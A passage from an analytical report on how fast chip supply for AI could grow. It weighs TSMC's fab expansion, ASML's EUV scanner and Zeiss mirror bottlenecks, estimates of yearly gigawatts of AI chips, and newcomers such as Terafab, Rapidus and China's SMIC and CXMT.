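To match polysilicon's five-year elasticity, TSMC would need to add about seven times as much capacity as it plans to. According to TVBS, it opened an average of about four fabs a year in the seven years before 2025, and has been expanding at twice that pace in 2025 and 2026. Doubling or tripling the planned additions seems possible with enough warning, but a sevenfold increase within five years looks out of reach.

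Toolmakers would have to grow a great deal even for TSMC to triple its equipment purchases. SEMI (2026) expects equipment spending at the world's fabs for 300-millimetre wafers, the standard size for advanced chips, to exceed $150 billion in 2027. If TSMC invests $75 billion that year and spends 70% of it on tools, it will account for about a third of the total. Tripling its purchases would then raise world equipment spending by about 70%, even if memory makers bought no extra tools. ASML's lithography machines may be harder to supply than most other tools.

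TSMC is also short of skilled construction workers, as 박 reports. In Arizona, a large budget did not quickly produce people who could install chipmaking tools. Experienced process engineers are even harder to find, because they learn over years of work which small changes in a tool's behaviour will ruin a batch, and instructions can't fully replace that experience. TSMC therefore staffs new fabs partly with people from old ones, and it sent American recruits to Taiwan for training before the first Arizona fab opened.

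New fabs draw their experienced staff from existing ones, which limits how fast a company can grow. If each fab can release 20% of its engineers every two years while it trains replacements, and a new fab needs experienced people for 30% of its posts, the number of fabs can grow by two-thirds every two years, or 3.6-fold in five years. If new fabs need only 20% experienced staff, the number can double every two years and grow 5.7-fold in five. These percentages are invented, but they show why training and automation could matter more than higher pay, which mostly moves engineers between companies.

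TSMC can transfer know-how between its own fabs. Its first Arizona fab reached yields comparable to those in Taiwan soon after it opened. Know-how spreads much more slowly between companies. Wei said in June that TSMC's South Korean competitor wants to catch up within ten years, and that it had set the same goal 20 years ago. He estimates that customers need about five years to switch to another foundry, including test chips and preparing capacity.

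TSMC needs five to seven years to develop a new process, such as its coming 1.4 nm generation, build the capacity and reach high volume. Copying existing fabs is faster, so in a sudden boom TSMC would get more chips by building more 3 nm and 2 nm fabs, though it would then have fewer engineers for the next generation.

### Gases, electricity and the ten-year horizon

Over ten years TSMC can train new engineers, and its suppliers can build new factories. Process gases are unlikely to be a lasting limit, because they make up a small part of a wafer's cost. In 2022 Russia's invasion of Ukraine stopped plants that supplied about half of the world's chip-grade neon, which older lithography machines need for their lasers. Neon prices rose more than tenfold for a time, but chipmakers drew on stocks, recycled more gas and bought from other suppliers. Helium supply could be harder to expand, because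 companies extract most helium from natural gas in a few countries, so supply depends on the gas industry's investments as well as the price of helium.

Electricity is a more serious constraint in Taiwan. TSMC already uses close to a tenth of the island's supply. If it quadrupled its output there without reducing the energy used per wafer, it would add more than a quarter to Taiwan's electricity consumption. Taiwan's generation has grown by only about 1% a year over the past decade. The island shut its last nuclear reactor in 2025 and imports nearly all its fuel. *Semicon Taiwan 2026 Kicks Off in Taipei* reports that the government plans more energy capacity to meet AI demand, but power plants and gas terminals also take years to build.

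TSMC can avoid this limit by building elsewhere. It expects its foreign fabs to reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next several years, which is small compared with its margin of about 66%. In July it raised its planned investment in Arizona from $165 billion to $265 billion, though Wei gave no firm schedule, saying it would depend on the market. TSMC is also considering sites in Texas. Huang estimates that moving the full manufacturing ecosystem to the United States would take five or ten years, or longer.

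## ASML's lithography machines

ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, will ship about 65 of its standard low-NA model in 2026, up from 44 in 2025, and hopes to ship about 110 in 2028. In October 2026 ASML said even this would not meet demand. TSMC and the memory makers can build many more fabs over five or ten years, but only if ASML can supply the scanners.

### How an EUV scanner works

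A scanner projects a shrunken image of a circuit pattern onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. ASML's older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a wavelength of 193 nanometres in the best of them. Its newer machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

The scanner's light source releases about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum. Laser pulses flatten each droplet and then heat it until it gives off EUV light. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, makes the source, and the German company Trumpf makes the laser.

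Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the scanner works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The light bounces off a mask, which carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and more mirrors focus the image onto the wafer. The German company Zeiss makes these mirrors. The scanner exposes an area of 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, while one stage moves the mask and another moves the wafer in the opposite direction. ASML makes the mask stage in Connecticut and the wafer stage in Europe.

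Each layer must line up with the one below to within about three nanometres, although the stages accelerate at up to nine times the force of gravity. These figures come from Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, in the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. ASML assembles and tests each scanner near Eindhoven, then takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it, which adds many months.

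### Mirrors and the people who make them

Even a very good EUV mirror absorbs about 30% of the light that hits it, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections. Zeiss has to polish each mirror until its surface is accurate to a fraction of a nanometre, then coat it with dozens of thin layers of molybdenum and silicon. An error in the shape or the coating can make the mirror useless.

Zeiss makes so few mirrors that the work is closer to a craft than to mass production. Patel estimates that each scanner contains about 18, so ASML's present output requires about 1,200 a year. He guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on them. As in TSMC's fabs, new staff need long training from experienced colleagues.

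Zeiss is the only supplier of these optics (Braun, 2026, *Zeiss investiert in zusätzliche Fertigungsflächen in Deutschland*). ASML said in its annual report for 2025 that Zeiss's capacity limits how many lithography machines ASML can make (James, 2026, *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*). Zeiss broke ground on an expansion of its main site in May 2022, and staff moved into the first new building, an office block, in July 2026. The whole project adds about 25,000 square metres for production and related work (Evertiq, 2026, *Zeiss SMT expands capacity in Oberkochen and key semiconductor markets*).

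The head of Zeiss's chip division said in August that the division could meet the high demand (Nieuws.nl's *Zeiss kan vraag aan* (2026)). That is plausible for the growth ASML had planned by then, because Zeiss had started building four years earlier. A further expansion started now might not help much before 2029 or 2030.

ASML has to plan production far ahead. In 2025 it told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer immersion scanners, its best DUV machines, than customers turned out to want, so shipments were weak in the first half of 2026. But ASML and its suppliers caught up quickly, and ASML expects to ship about 130 in 2026, as many as in 2025. Suppliers that already have the space and staff can evidently speed up within a few quarters.

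### ASML's plans

In March, Patel expected ASML to make about 80 EUV scanners in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, even if its suppliers expanded very aggressively. ASML's own plans soon exceeded this forecast. The April figures below come from a Reuters report reproduced in *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI chip demand boosts new orders* (Nenni, 2026). The July figures are calculated from percentages in a press release by ASML (2026).

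| Low-NA scanners shipped in | Plan in April 2026 | Plan in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60 | about 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | about 85 |
| 2028 | no figure | about 110 (under study) |

ASML also makes a few High-NA scanners, which brought its EUV total for 2025 to 48.

Demand outgrew these plans. In May ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, promised shareholders that the company would do everything possible to avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck (van Gerven, *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*, 2026). By July ASML had sold nearly all of its 2027 output, and customers had begun making down payments on their orders (Morningstar, *ASML Earnings*, 2026). In October Fouquet said that planned supply would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, and that some customers already wanted to order for 2029 and 2030 (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply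 in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Patel was too pessimistic about ASML's output, but his prediction of a shortage looks right so far.

ASML can expand this quickly partly because of an earlier shortage. At the peak of the Covid boom it could meet only about half of demand, van Gerven writes, so it invested in capacity that it could bring into use later. In 2022 ASML aimed to be able to make 90 EUV scanners a year by 2025 or 2026. Orders then slowed, and it never needed that many. The 85 scanners planned for 2027 are within that target, and only the 2028 figure exceeds it.

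### Building scanners faster

Fouquet told investors that ASML could achieve both 30% increases in its existing clean rooms (*Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). The company assembles scanners in separate cabins, so its output depends on how many cabins it has and how long each scanner occupies one. ASML is moving prototypes and research machines out of the cabins to make room for production.

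It is also cutting cycle time, the time from the start of assembly to shipment. This was about 22 weeks in late 2025 or early 2026, and ASML wants to reduce it to 15 or 16, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. ASML does this by testing less and by removing delays at suppliers. At 22 weeks, building 65 scanners a year means working on about 28 at any time:

65 × 22 ÷ 52 ≈ 28

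If each scanner took 15.5 weeks, the same cabins could produce about 92 a year, or 42% more. Two 30% increases compound to 69%, so the remaining gain of about 19% would have to come from the freed cabins. The shorter cycle probably contributes less than 42%, because ASML must have achieved part of the reduction already in 2026.

These gains are hard to repeat. Another 42% gain from faster assembly alone would require a cycle time of 11 weeks, and ASML can clear the research machines out of its cabins only once. ASML will probably need new buildings to make more than about 110 scanners a year. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that the company began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September.

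A customer who ordered a scanner today would wait more than a year for delivery and then several months for installation. Making the chips and installing them in a data centre would take more time, so the first AI chips from that scanner would be in use two to three years from now, even if ASML had a free place in its queue.

### Upgrades to installed scanners

Fabs can get more from their existing scanners much sooner than they can get new ones. ASML sells upgrades for every version of its low-NA and immersion scanners. Many consist mainly of software and take little machine time to install, according to a July video interview by ASML (2026). They also need no extra clean-room space. In the third quarter of 2026, service and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion, €400 million more than ASML had forecast, mainly because customers bought more upgrades (ASML's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript*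 (2026)).

ASML has not said how much these upgrades add across all installed scanners, but its new models give a rough guide. Its current best model processes 230 wafers an hour, and the 3800F, which arrives in small numbers in 2027, will process 260, or 13% more. Fabs will have roughly 340 EUV scanners at the end of 2026, based on Patel's estimate of the number already installed. If upgrades made all of them 13% faster, the gain would equal 44 new scanners, two-thirds of ASML's output for the year.

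The wafer capacity ASML ships is also growing faster than the number of machines, because newer models are faster. ASML plans to ship 30% more scanners in 2027 than in 2026, and they will provide about 45% more wafer capacity because it is phasing out a slower model. By 2031 it expects a brighter light source to let a scanner process about 330 wafers an hour, according to a summary of first-quarter results by ASML (2026). That is 43% more than today, or growth of about 7% a year.

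### Patel's estimate of 200 gigawatts a year

Patel uses the supply of EUV scanners to estimate how many AI chips the world could make in 2030. He starts with a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which needs about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 of 5 nm logic and 170,000 of DRAM. Each 3 nm wafer passes through an EUV scanner about 20 times, once for each of its finest layers, for a total of 1.1 million exposures. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million, which implies that each DRAM wafer needs about five exposures.

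He assumes that a scanner exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 exposures a year

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4, which Patel rounds up to 3.5 scanners to make the chips for one new gigawatt every year. He estimates that fabs had 250 to 300 scanners at the start of 2026 and will have about 700 by the end of 2030. If they made only AI chips, 700 scanners would support 200 gigawatts a year. For comparison, he expects American data centres to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026.

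The assumption of 75 wafers an hour looks low next to ASML's figure of 230. But ASML measures speed at a low dose of light, and one commenter on Nenni's page argues that a realistic dose is twice as high. Doubling the dose at most halves the speed, so ASML's newest scanners should still process at least 115 wafers an hour while running. Older scanners are slower, and all scanners lose time between batches. By 2030 more than half of the scanners will be models shipped since 2026, so an average of 100 wafers an hour seems reasonable.

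Patel may have counted too few exposures, because newer logic and DRAM processes use EUV for more layers. He also says that AI will not get all the scanners. The table below keeps his figure of 700 scanners and changes his other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Scanners per gigawatt a year | Largest output, gigawatts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's figures, before rounding | 3.4 | 207 |
| 100 wafers an hour | 2.5 | 276 |
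| 25% more exposures | 4.2 | 166 |
| AI gets 60% of scanner time | 3.4 | 124 |
| All three changes | 3.2 | 132 |

Patel's date for the limit is also slightly early. Fabs would have 700 scanners only at the end of 2030, and the newest would still be being assembled or tested. An average of around 600 might be running that year, enough for about 170 gigawatts on his other assumptions, and many of the resulting chips would not be in use until 2031. An estimate of 100 to 200 gigawatts a year around 2030 therefore seems more realistic than a fixed ceiling of 200. Even 100 gigawatts would be at least five times what America is adding in 2026.

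### Growth to 2031 and 2036

ASML's newer plans raise Patel's limit less than one might expect, because most of the scanners in use in 2030 will have been shipped in earlier years. If fabs start with 275 scanners and add 65 in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028, they will have 535 at the end of 2028. If ASML then shipped 110 a year, fabs would have 755 by the end of 2030, enough for 216 gigawatts a year at 3.5 scanners per gigawatt. If shipments instead grew by 30% a year, fabs would have 864, enough for 247 gigawatts a year.

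The differences grow over longer periods. Morningstar expects ASML's sales to grow by a high single-digit percentage a year in 2029 and 2030, with little new capacity, so the first row below assumes 8% growth in shipments from 2029. All three rows leave out machine retirements and faster models.

| Growth in shipments after 2028 | Scanners, end of 2031 | Gigawatts a year | Scanners, end of 2036 | Gigawatts a year |
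|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% a year | 920 | 260 | 1,800 | 510 |
| 30% a year | 1,110 | 320 | 3,950 | 1,130 |
| 50% a year | 1,320 | 380 | 8,660 | 2,480 |

If growth would otherwise be 8% and a tenfold price rise kept it at 30%, there would be 20% more scanners after five years and 2.2 times as many after ten. These increases imply price elasticities of 0.08 and 0.34 respectively. If the price rise kept growth at 50% instead, the elasticities would be 0.16 and 0.68.

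Growth of 30% a year after 2028 would be a strong response. ASML's shipments are set to grow by about 36% a year between 2025 and 2028, but it had spare capacity to use. At 30% a year, ASML would have to ship about 240 scanners in 2031 and 900 in 2036. Zeiss and the other suppliers would need to start new buildings every few years, well before the orders arrived. At 50% a year, ASML would ship about 2,800 scanners in 2036, 43 times as many as in 2026, which is hard to believe for this kind of machine.

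On the 30% path, scanners might not be the bottleneck in 2036, because fabs could make enough chips each year to draw 1,130 gigawatts, almost a third of the electricity the world now generates.

### What ten times the price would buy

AI companies could easily afford to pay ten times as much for scanners. Patel puts the cost of 3.5 scanners at $1.2 billion and that of a gigawatt of AI capacity at $50 billion. A tenfold scanner price would add $10.8 billion, or 22%, to the cost of a gigawatt if the scanners were charged entirely to one year's chips. But scanners can work for ten years or more, and in ten years 3.5 of them could supply ten gigawatts. Spread over that capacity, the extra cost is about $1.1 billion per gigawatt, or 2%.

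ASML has not tried to charge anything like that. It ties its prices to how much better each model performs, and Patel says it has never raised them by more than the improvement. In October it said it had finished negotiating higher prices with its main customers. The increases will take full effect only from 2028 because customers order so far ahead. A tenfold rise in chip prices would therefore mostly bring ASML more orders, much as it would for TSMC.

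Money could still speed up some of the work. ASML could hire assemblers before it needs them, run more shifts, and pay smaller suppliers for spare machines and stocks of parts. Patel estimates that ASML has more than ten thousand suppliers, including its suppliers' own suppliers, and a shortage of one cheap part can delay a whole scanner. A second production line for such a part would cost very little compared with the value of the chips lost to the delay. Zeiss could start a new building sooner if ASML or its customers guaranteed to pay for it even if demand fell.

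In 2012 three of ASML's customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, agreed to invest €3.85 billion in ASML shares and contribute another €1.38 billion to research, largely to speed up EUV. Fabs did not begin mass production with EUV until about 2018 or 2019. Extra money should bring faster results now, because making more copies of a scanner is much easier than inventing one, but training mirror specialists and finishing clean rooms would still take more than a few months.

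A rival supplier is unlikely to help within five years. Köhler (2026) reports in *Ist die Stellung von Zeiss auf dem Weltmarkt durch China gefährdet?* that a Chinese prototype can produce EUV light but had not made a working chip by September.

### Making chips with older scanners

Chipmakers can print fine patterns without EUV through multiple patterning. An immersion scanner can print lines about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure. To print lines closer together, engineers split the pattern across several masks and print each part in the gaps left by the others. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way, and Chinese fabs still do.

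The method becomes expensive for newer chips. If each of the 20 EUV layers on a 3 nm wafer needed three immersion exposures instead, the wafer would go through 40 more exposures, each with its own etching and cleaning. If each extra exposure ruined just 0.5% of the chips, the 40 together would ruin 18%. Each wafer would also spend longer in the fab, and the fab would need more etching machines, for which TSMC does not have the clean-room space.

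DRAM is a better place to save EUV scanners. Micron made all its DRAM without them until its latest process, 1-gamma. Memory makers are now replacing multiple patterning with EUV because it costs less, according to ASML, and a much higher scanner price could reverse this. DRAM accounts for about 40% of the EUV exposures in Patel's calculation. Without those exposures, a gigawatt would need 2 scanners instead of 3.4, and 700 scanners would be enough for about 345 gigawatts a year. Memory makers could avoid only some of these exposures, since they are short of clean rooms too. Immersion scanners are also in demand, though ASML plans to raise their output by 30% in 2027 and may do so again in 2028.

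Patel's interviewer suggested that AI companies could also go back to 7 nm chips, noting that Nvidia's 7 nm A100 from 2020 performs about a third as many 16-bit calculations per second as a Blackwell chip. Patel replied that the gap is much larger in practice, because AI models run on many chips at once and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. He says Blackwell can run some models about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, Hopper, when users want quick answers.

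That example supports the interviewer as much as Patel, because TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell with closely related processes. Most of the difference between them must come from chip design and networking, and Nvidia could use some of those improvements in a new 7 nm chip. The interviewer's rough guess is that older fabs could make 150,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. If each provided a third as much computing power as a 3 nm wafer, they would be equivalent to 50,000 wafers a month at 3 nm, or 28% of TSMC's reported 3 nm capacity at the end of 2026. The 7 nm chips would use much more electricity for the same work. Patel accepts that buyers might want them anyway if computing became valuable enough, which could well be the case if prices rose tenfold.

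### High-NA scanners

High-NA scanners collect light from a wider range of angles, which lets them print finer details. NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of that range:

smallest detail = k × wavelength ÷ NA

Here k depends on the chemicals and the printing method. Standard EUV scanners have an NA of 0.33 and High-NA scanners have 0.55. If k is 0.33, moving from standard to High-NA scanners shrinks the smallest printable detail from 13.5 to 8.1 nanometres. One High-NA exposure can replace two or three standard exposures on the finest layers, which frees standard scanners for other work.

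Few fabs will benefit from High-NA scanners soon. Intel already uses them for some of its processors, and Samsung plans to use them in mass production from 2028, but TSMC will wait until about 2030. The scanners also expose only half the usual area at once, about 430 square millimetres, while the largest AI dies cover about 800. Designers would have to use smaller dies or join two exposures precisely. ASML and TSMC are leading a group that wants to introduce larger masks in the first half of the 2030s, which would solve this.

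High-NA scanners also need larger mirrors from Zeiss, so making more of these scanners could mean making fewer low-NA ones. ASML says this is not a problem at present volumes.

### Moving scanners between products

The scanners that print AI chips can also print phone processors, PC chips and ordinary DRAM. At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, the 20 gigawatts that America is adding in 2026 would take up about 70, or roughly a quarter of those in use. AI companies could therefore get several times as many chips if they could outbid everyone else for all the existing scanners.

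This would be much harder than the fraction suggests. AI already takes almost 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers, and many of the other scanners are in memory fabs, Intel's fabs or TSMC's 5 nm and 2 nm lines. A fab that switches to a different process also has to adapt its other machines, and the chip designer has to redesign the chip. AI chips work alongside processors, network chips and DRAM, so some of the scanners that don't make AI chips already make other chips for AI data centres.

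New scanners are easier to redirect, because ASML can deliver them to whichever customers need them most. It expects its sales to memory makers to grow by more than 75% in 2026, compared with just over 25% for advanced logic. Sending more scanners to the makers of the scarcest chips raises AI output even if ASML builds no more scanners in total, as long as those buyers have clean rooms ready.

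## New entrants: Terafab and China's chipmakers

High prices brought dozens of new polysilicon plants into operation within about five years. Leading-edge chips are much harder to make than polysilicon, but several well-funded newcomers are trying. Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX are building a chip factory called Terafab in Texas, the start-up Rapidus has one in Japan, and China has been building up its own chipmakers for more than a decade. Together they might add about 5% to the world's leading-edge output within five years.

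### Terafab's plans

Musk announced Terafab in March 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI Chip Project to Kick Off in Texas* (2026) noted that he has no background in chipmaking and has a history of over-promising. Intel joined in April. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said that Terafab aimed to produce a terawatt of computing power a year (McLaughlin, *Intel to Join SpaceX, xAI, and Tesla's Terafab Project in Texas*, 2026). A year's output of chips would together draw 1,000 gigawatts, about 50 times what American data centres are adding in 2026.

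Terafab has two sites, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas*. Construction of a research fab began in April at Tesla's campus in Austin. The main factory, in rural Grimes County, has an initial budget of $16.8 billion and should eventually have more than 100 million square feet of floor space. Electrek (2026) notes that this is over ten times the floor space of TSMC's biggest fabs. Terafab wants to make masks and print, package and test chips in one place. It hopes to cut the design cycle from six to nine months to a few weeks, according to 张 (2026), in *400亿美元大单！马斯克旗下Terafab考虑向ASML采购光刻机*.

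| | Stated plan | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research fab, Austin | pilot production in mid-2027 | under construction |
| Main factory, Grimes County | volume production in the second half of 2028 | first foundations poured by September |
| EUV scanners | up to 100 by 2030 | first one due in early 2027 |
| Output | a million wafers a month from about 2032 | none |

快科技's *马斯克豪掷400亿美元欲买100台光刻机！阿斯麦却不敢把订单算进去* (2026) gives the pilot date, and Jin's *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (2026) reports on the foundations. Musk called the 2028 date "highly aspirational", with "big error bars", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*.

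Terafab has told ASML that it needs the 100 scanners but has not yet ordered them. They would cost about $40 billion (东方财富网, *Terafab进度延迟也不放缓脚步 据悉将向阿斯麦订购400亿美元设备*, 2026), more than twice the factory's initial budget.

Terafab's target is 700,000 memory wafers and 300,000 logic wafers a month, according to a Nikkei report cited in 金融界's *马斯克Terafab的疯狂计划* (2026). The memory target is close to Samsung's entire current DRAM capacity. On Patel's figures, a gigawatt of AI chips needs about 61,000 logic wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers, so Terafab would make enough logic for 59 gigawatts a year and enough memory for 49. Its terawatt goal would need about 20 times as many wafers.

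The investor Ron Baron estimated that Terafab could cost $1 trillion in total. Musk did not dispute the scale but said the spending would come in stages. If $1 trillion paid for the target of a million wafers a month, each wafer of monthly capacity would cost $1 million, and the initial $16.8 billion would pay for about 17,000 wafers a month.

SpaceX can afford to start Terafab. It had $100 billion in cash and securities in June and spent $18.4 billion on buildings and equipment in one quarter, according to SpaceX (2026). Managers gave no figure when an analyst asked what Terafab would need.

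### How ASML and TSMC have responded

In July ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said its expansion plans for 2027 and 2028 took Terafab into account (Reuters' *ASML financial guidance includes Terafab plans, CFO says*). But in December 快科技 reported that ASML had left almost all of Terafab's possible orders out of its internal forecasts because it considered Musk's plans too aggressive. Both reports could be true if ASML has planned for a few scanners for Terafab's first lines but not 100.

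If ASML's shipments grow by 8% a year after 2028, 100 scanners would be almost a quarter of what it ships from 2027 to 2030. Established customers want those machines too. SK Hynix bought about 30 in early 2026 and paid extra for faster delivery, according to an article by the investor Nilesh Jasani in Asia Times.

Terafab's own construction has delayed it so far. ASML was due to deliver the first scanner at the end of 2026, but the test line was not ready for it. Tom's Hardware's October report, *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027*, gave a later date and suggested that the machine could sit idle while builders finish the research fab.

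TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that TSMC was discussing how it might use Terafab's capacity, 金融界 reports. If TSMC ran some of the lines, it could supply the know-how that Terafab lacks, while Musk's companies paid for the building. But Wei may not need such a deal. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC is asserting its bargaining power more and more openly.

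### Recipes, yield and engineers

Anyone outside China with enough money can order the main machines for a leading-edge fab. ASML sells the scanners, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron sell most of the machines that deposit and etch the layers. Asia Times argues that buying these machines is easy compared with accumulating the tens of thousands of small corrections that a chipmaker makes over decades.

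Many of these corrections are in the process recipes, which specify the temperature, pressure, gas flow and timing of each step. Small errors matter because there are so many steps. If each of 1,000 steps ruins one chip in 1,000, only 37% of the chips work, compared with 90% if each step ruins one in 10,000. Engineers therefore have to find hundreds of faults that are each almost invisible, and one step can cause a defect that only shows up many steps later.

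A new fab learns slowly because each wafer spends three to four months in production. Suppose a fab starts with one defect per square centimetre and needs to reach 0.1. If engineers remove 40% of the remaining defects in each four-month cycle, they need about a year and a half, but if they remove only 20%, they need almost three and a half years. Experienced engineers remove more per cycle because they have seen similar faults before, and a company that processes more wafers collects more evidence. TSMC has both advantages but still took almost two years to raise its 3 nm yields, according to 金融界.

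A newcomer can buy some of this know-how. Peddie's *Tesla, SpaceX bet big on Terafab* reports that Terafab licenses Intel's newest process. But a process depends on the exact machines and building it was developed in, which is why Intel has traditionally copied its own fabs down to small details of the pipework. Intel also stopped making DRAM in 1985, so its licence would help little with the memory wafers that make up 70% of Terafab's target.

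Hiring can help more than Asia Times suggests. Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC, joined Samsung in 2011 and helped it launch a 14 nm process in 2015, around the time TSMC launched its 16 nm process. He moved to the Chinese foundry SMIC in 2017, and SMIC started 14 nm production in 2019. But both companies already had working fabs and thousands of engineers. Terafab has neither, and it is hiring while every chipmaker is expanding.

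### The record of Intel, Samsung and Rapidus

Intel led the industry for decades, but its 10 nm process reached volume production only in 2019, about three years late. In 2021 it promised to regain the lead by 2025, and it began making processors on its new 18A process in late 2025. Even with its own research, fabs and experienced staff, Intel needed more than four years to get close to TSMC again, and it still had to win large outside customers.

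Samsung started 3 nm production in June 2022, about six months before TSMC, but low yields kept most large customers away. Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas, was meant to open in 2024. Electrek reported in August 2026 that the fab was producing Tesla's AI5 chip, while 张 described this as trial production in December. Tesla has signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung for the AI5's successor, the AI6.

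Rapidus is the closest comparison for Terafab because it started from nothing. Eight Japanese companies founded it in 2022 with government support, and IBM supplied the process technology. According to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026), by mid-2026 it had EUV equipment running and a working 2 nm prototype, but no customer had committed to a large order. It plans to begin mass production in 2027, five years after its founding. Asia Times reports an initial target of 6,000 wafers a month, rising later to 30,000, and public funding of about $15 billion. The higher target is a third of TSMC's reported 2 nm capacity at the end of 2026.

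The same article lists companies that dropped out of leading-edge production, such as IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, and concludes that they lacked manufacturing skill rather than money. IBM doesn't fit this explanation well. It paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its chip factories but kept its research, which was good enough for Rapidus to build on a decade later. IBM's main problem was that it sold too few chips to pay for each new generation of fabs. A tenfold price rise would solve that problem for a newcomer, but it would not make engineers learn much faster.

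### Could Terafab succeed?

Terafab has some advantages over Rapidus. Musk's companies need chips for cars, robots and data centres, so Terafab can start building without waiting for outside customers to sign contracts. They also seem less afraid of overbuilding than TSMC. Musk told investors in August that memory output was growing by about 20% a year while demand was growing by 200% or more. Suppliers are also taking the project more seriously. Terafab's buyers visited Japan in November to discuss delivery dates, and the chief executive of Advantest, which makes chip-testing machines, said the project was becoming real.

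Musk said in August that SpaceX would build its data centres exclusively with Nvidia's chips. Unless that changes, Terafab cannot count on those data centres as a market for its AI chips, and would depend more on Tesla's cars and robots and on other uses in space. Tesla is already considering Intel's existing fabs as a backup for making its AI5 chip. *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that suppliers and analysts doubt both the schedule and the demand.

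Reaching volume production in late 2028, as Terafab plans, would be fast even for TSMC. Builders had only just started on the Grimes County foundations in September 2026, which leaves about two years. TSMC's first Arizona fab took three and a half years, even with a proven process and experienced staff from Taiwan. At that pace, Terafab would start production in spring 2030 and then still have to improve its yield. TSMC doesn't expect to make 2 nm chips in Arizona until the end of the decade, according to The Next Web.

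### China's advanced chips

China shows what a country can do with money and urgency but without EUV. Its national chip fund has raised about 690 billion yuan (roughly $95 billion) in three rounds since 2014. ASML has never shipped an EUV scanner there, because export restrictions have blocked sales since 2019.

SMIC nevertheless makes 7 nm-class chips using multiple patterning on immersion scanners. Huawei put such a chip in a phone in 2023. According to Asia Times, TechInsights' measurements place the chip's 2025 successor, the Kirin 9030, between 7 nm and 5 nm.

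SMIC doesn't publish its yields. Asia Times puts them at 20–40% for 7 nm, compared with more than 80% at TSMC, and at under 20% for SMIC's 5 nm-class process, but gives no sources. It also says SMIC's chips cost only about 50% more than TSMC's, which is hard to reconcile with those yields. If SMIC got half as many working chips from each wafer, its wafers would have to cost a quarter less than TSMC's to keep the difference to 50%, even though they go through more steps. So either SMIC's yields are higher than Asia Times reports or its chips cost more.

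SMIC's advanced capacity is also uncertain, with estimates from 2025 ranging from roughly 20,000 to 50,000 wafers a month. At 40,000 wafers and a 30% yield, SMIC would get as many working chips as TSMC would from 15,000 wafers at 7 nm. If a 7 nm wafer provides a third as much computing power as a 3 nm wafer, that output equals about 5,000 of TSMC's 3 nm wafers a month, or 3% of its reported 3 nm capacity.

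China has done better in ordinary memory. CXMT, its largest DRAM maker, was founded in 2016 and started selling chips in 2019. It bought technical documents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, and hired engineers from established firms. Estimates of its 2025 capacity range from 200,000 to 300,000 wafers a month. In October 2026 DIGITIMES reported that CXMT aimed to mass-produce DDR5 modules for servers by the end of the year. So CXMT took about nine years to build less than half the memory capacity that Terafab aims to have by 2032, and ten to approach mass production of current server memory.

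### China's own machines

China is also trying to replace the foreign machines in its fabs. Domestic suppliers' share of the equipment rose from about 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, according to Asia Times. If it kept rising by ten percentage points a year, it would reach 100% in 2032, but China is far behind in lithography machines, which are the hardest to replace.

| Type of scanner | What Chinese firms have demonstrated | Production use |
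|---|---|---|
| Older DUV, 90 nm class | complete machines | yes |
| Immersion DUV, 28 nm class | a machine that SMIC began testing in September 2025 | none reported |
| EUV | a prototype that produces EUV light | none, and no working chip by September 2026 |

The light source in China's EUV prototype reportedly produces 100 to 150 watts, compared with more than 250 for ASML's. With the same mirrors and dose, the prototype could expose about half as many wafers an hour as ASML's machines. China would also need a mirror maker that can match Zeiss.

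ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes to research centres in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with EUV about 12 years later. At the same pace, China's 2025 prototype would lead to mass production in about 2037. Chinese engineers could be faster because they know the method works and can study ASML's solutions. Asia Times cites forecasts of a first production attempt in 2028 and a competitive machine in 2030, but expects both to slip by two years. Even then, Chinese factories would have to learn to make the machine in large numbers.

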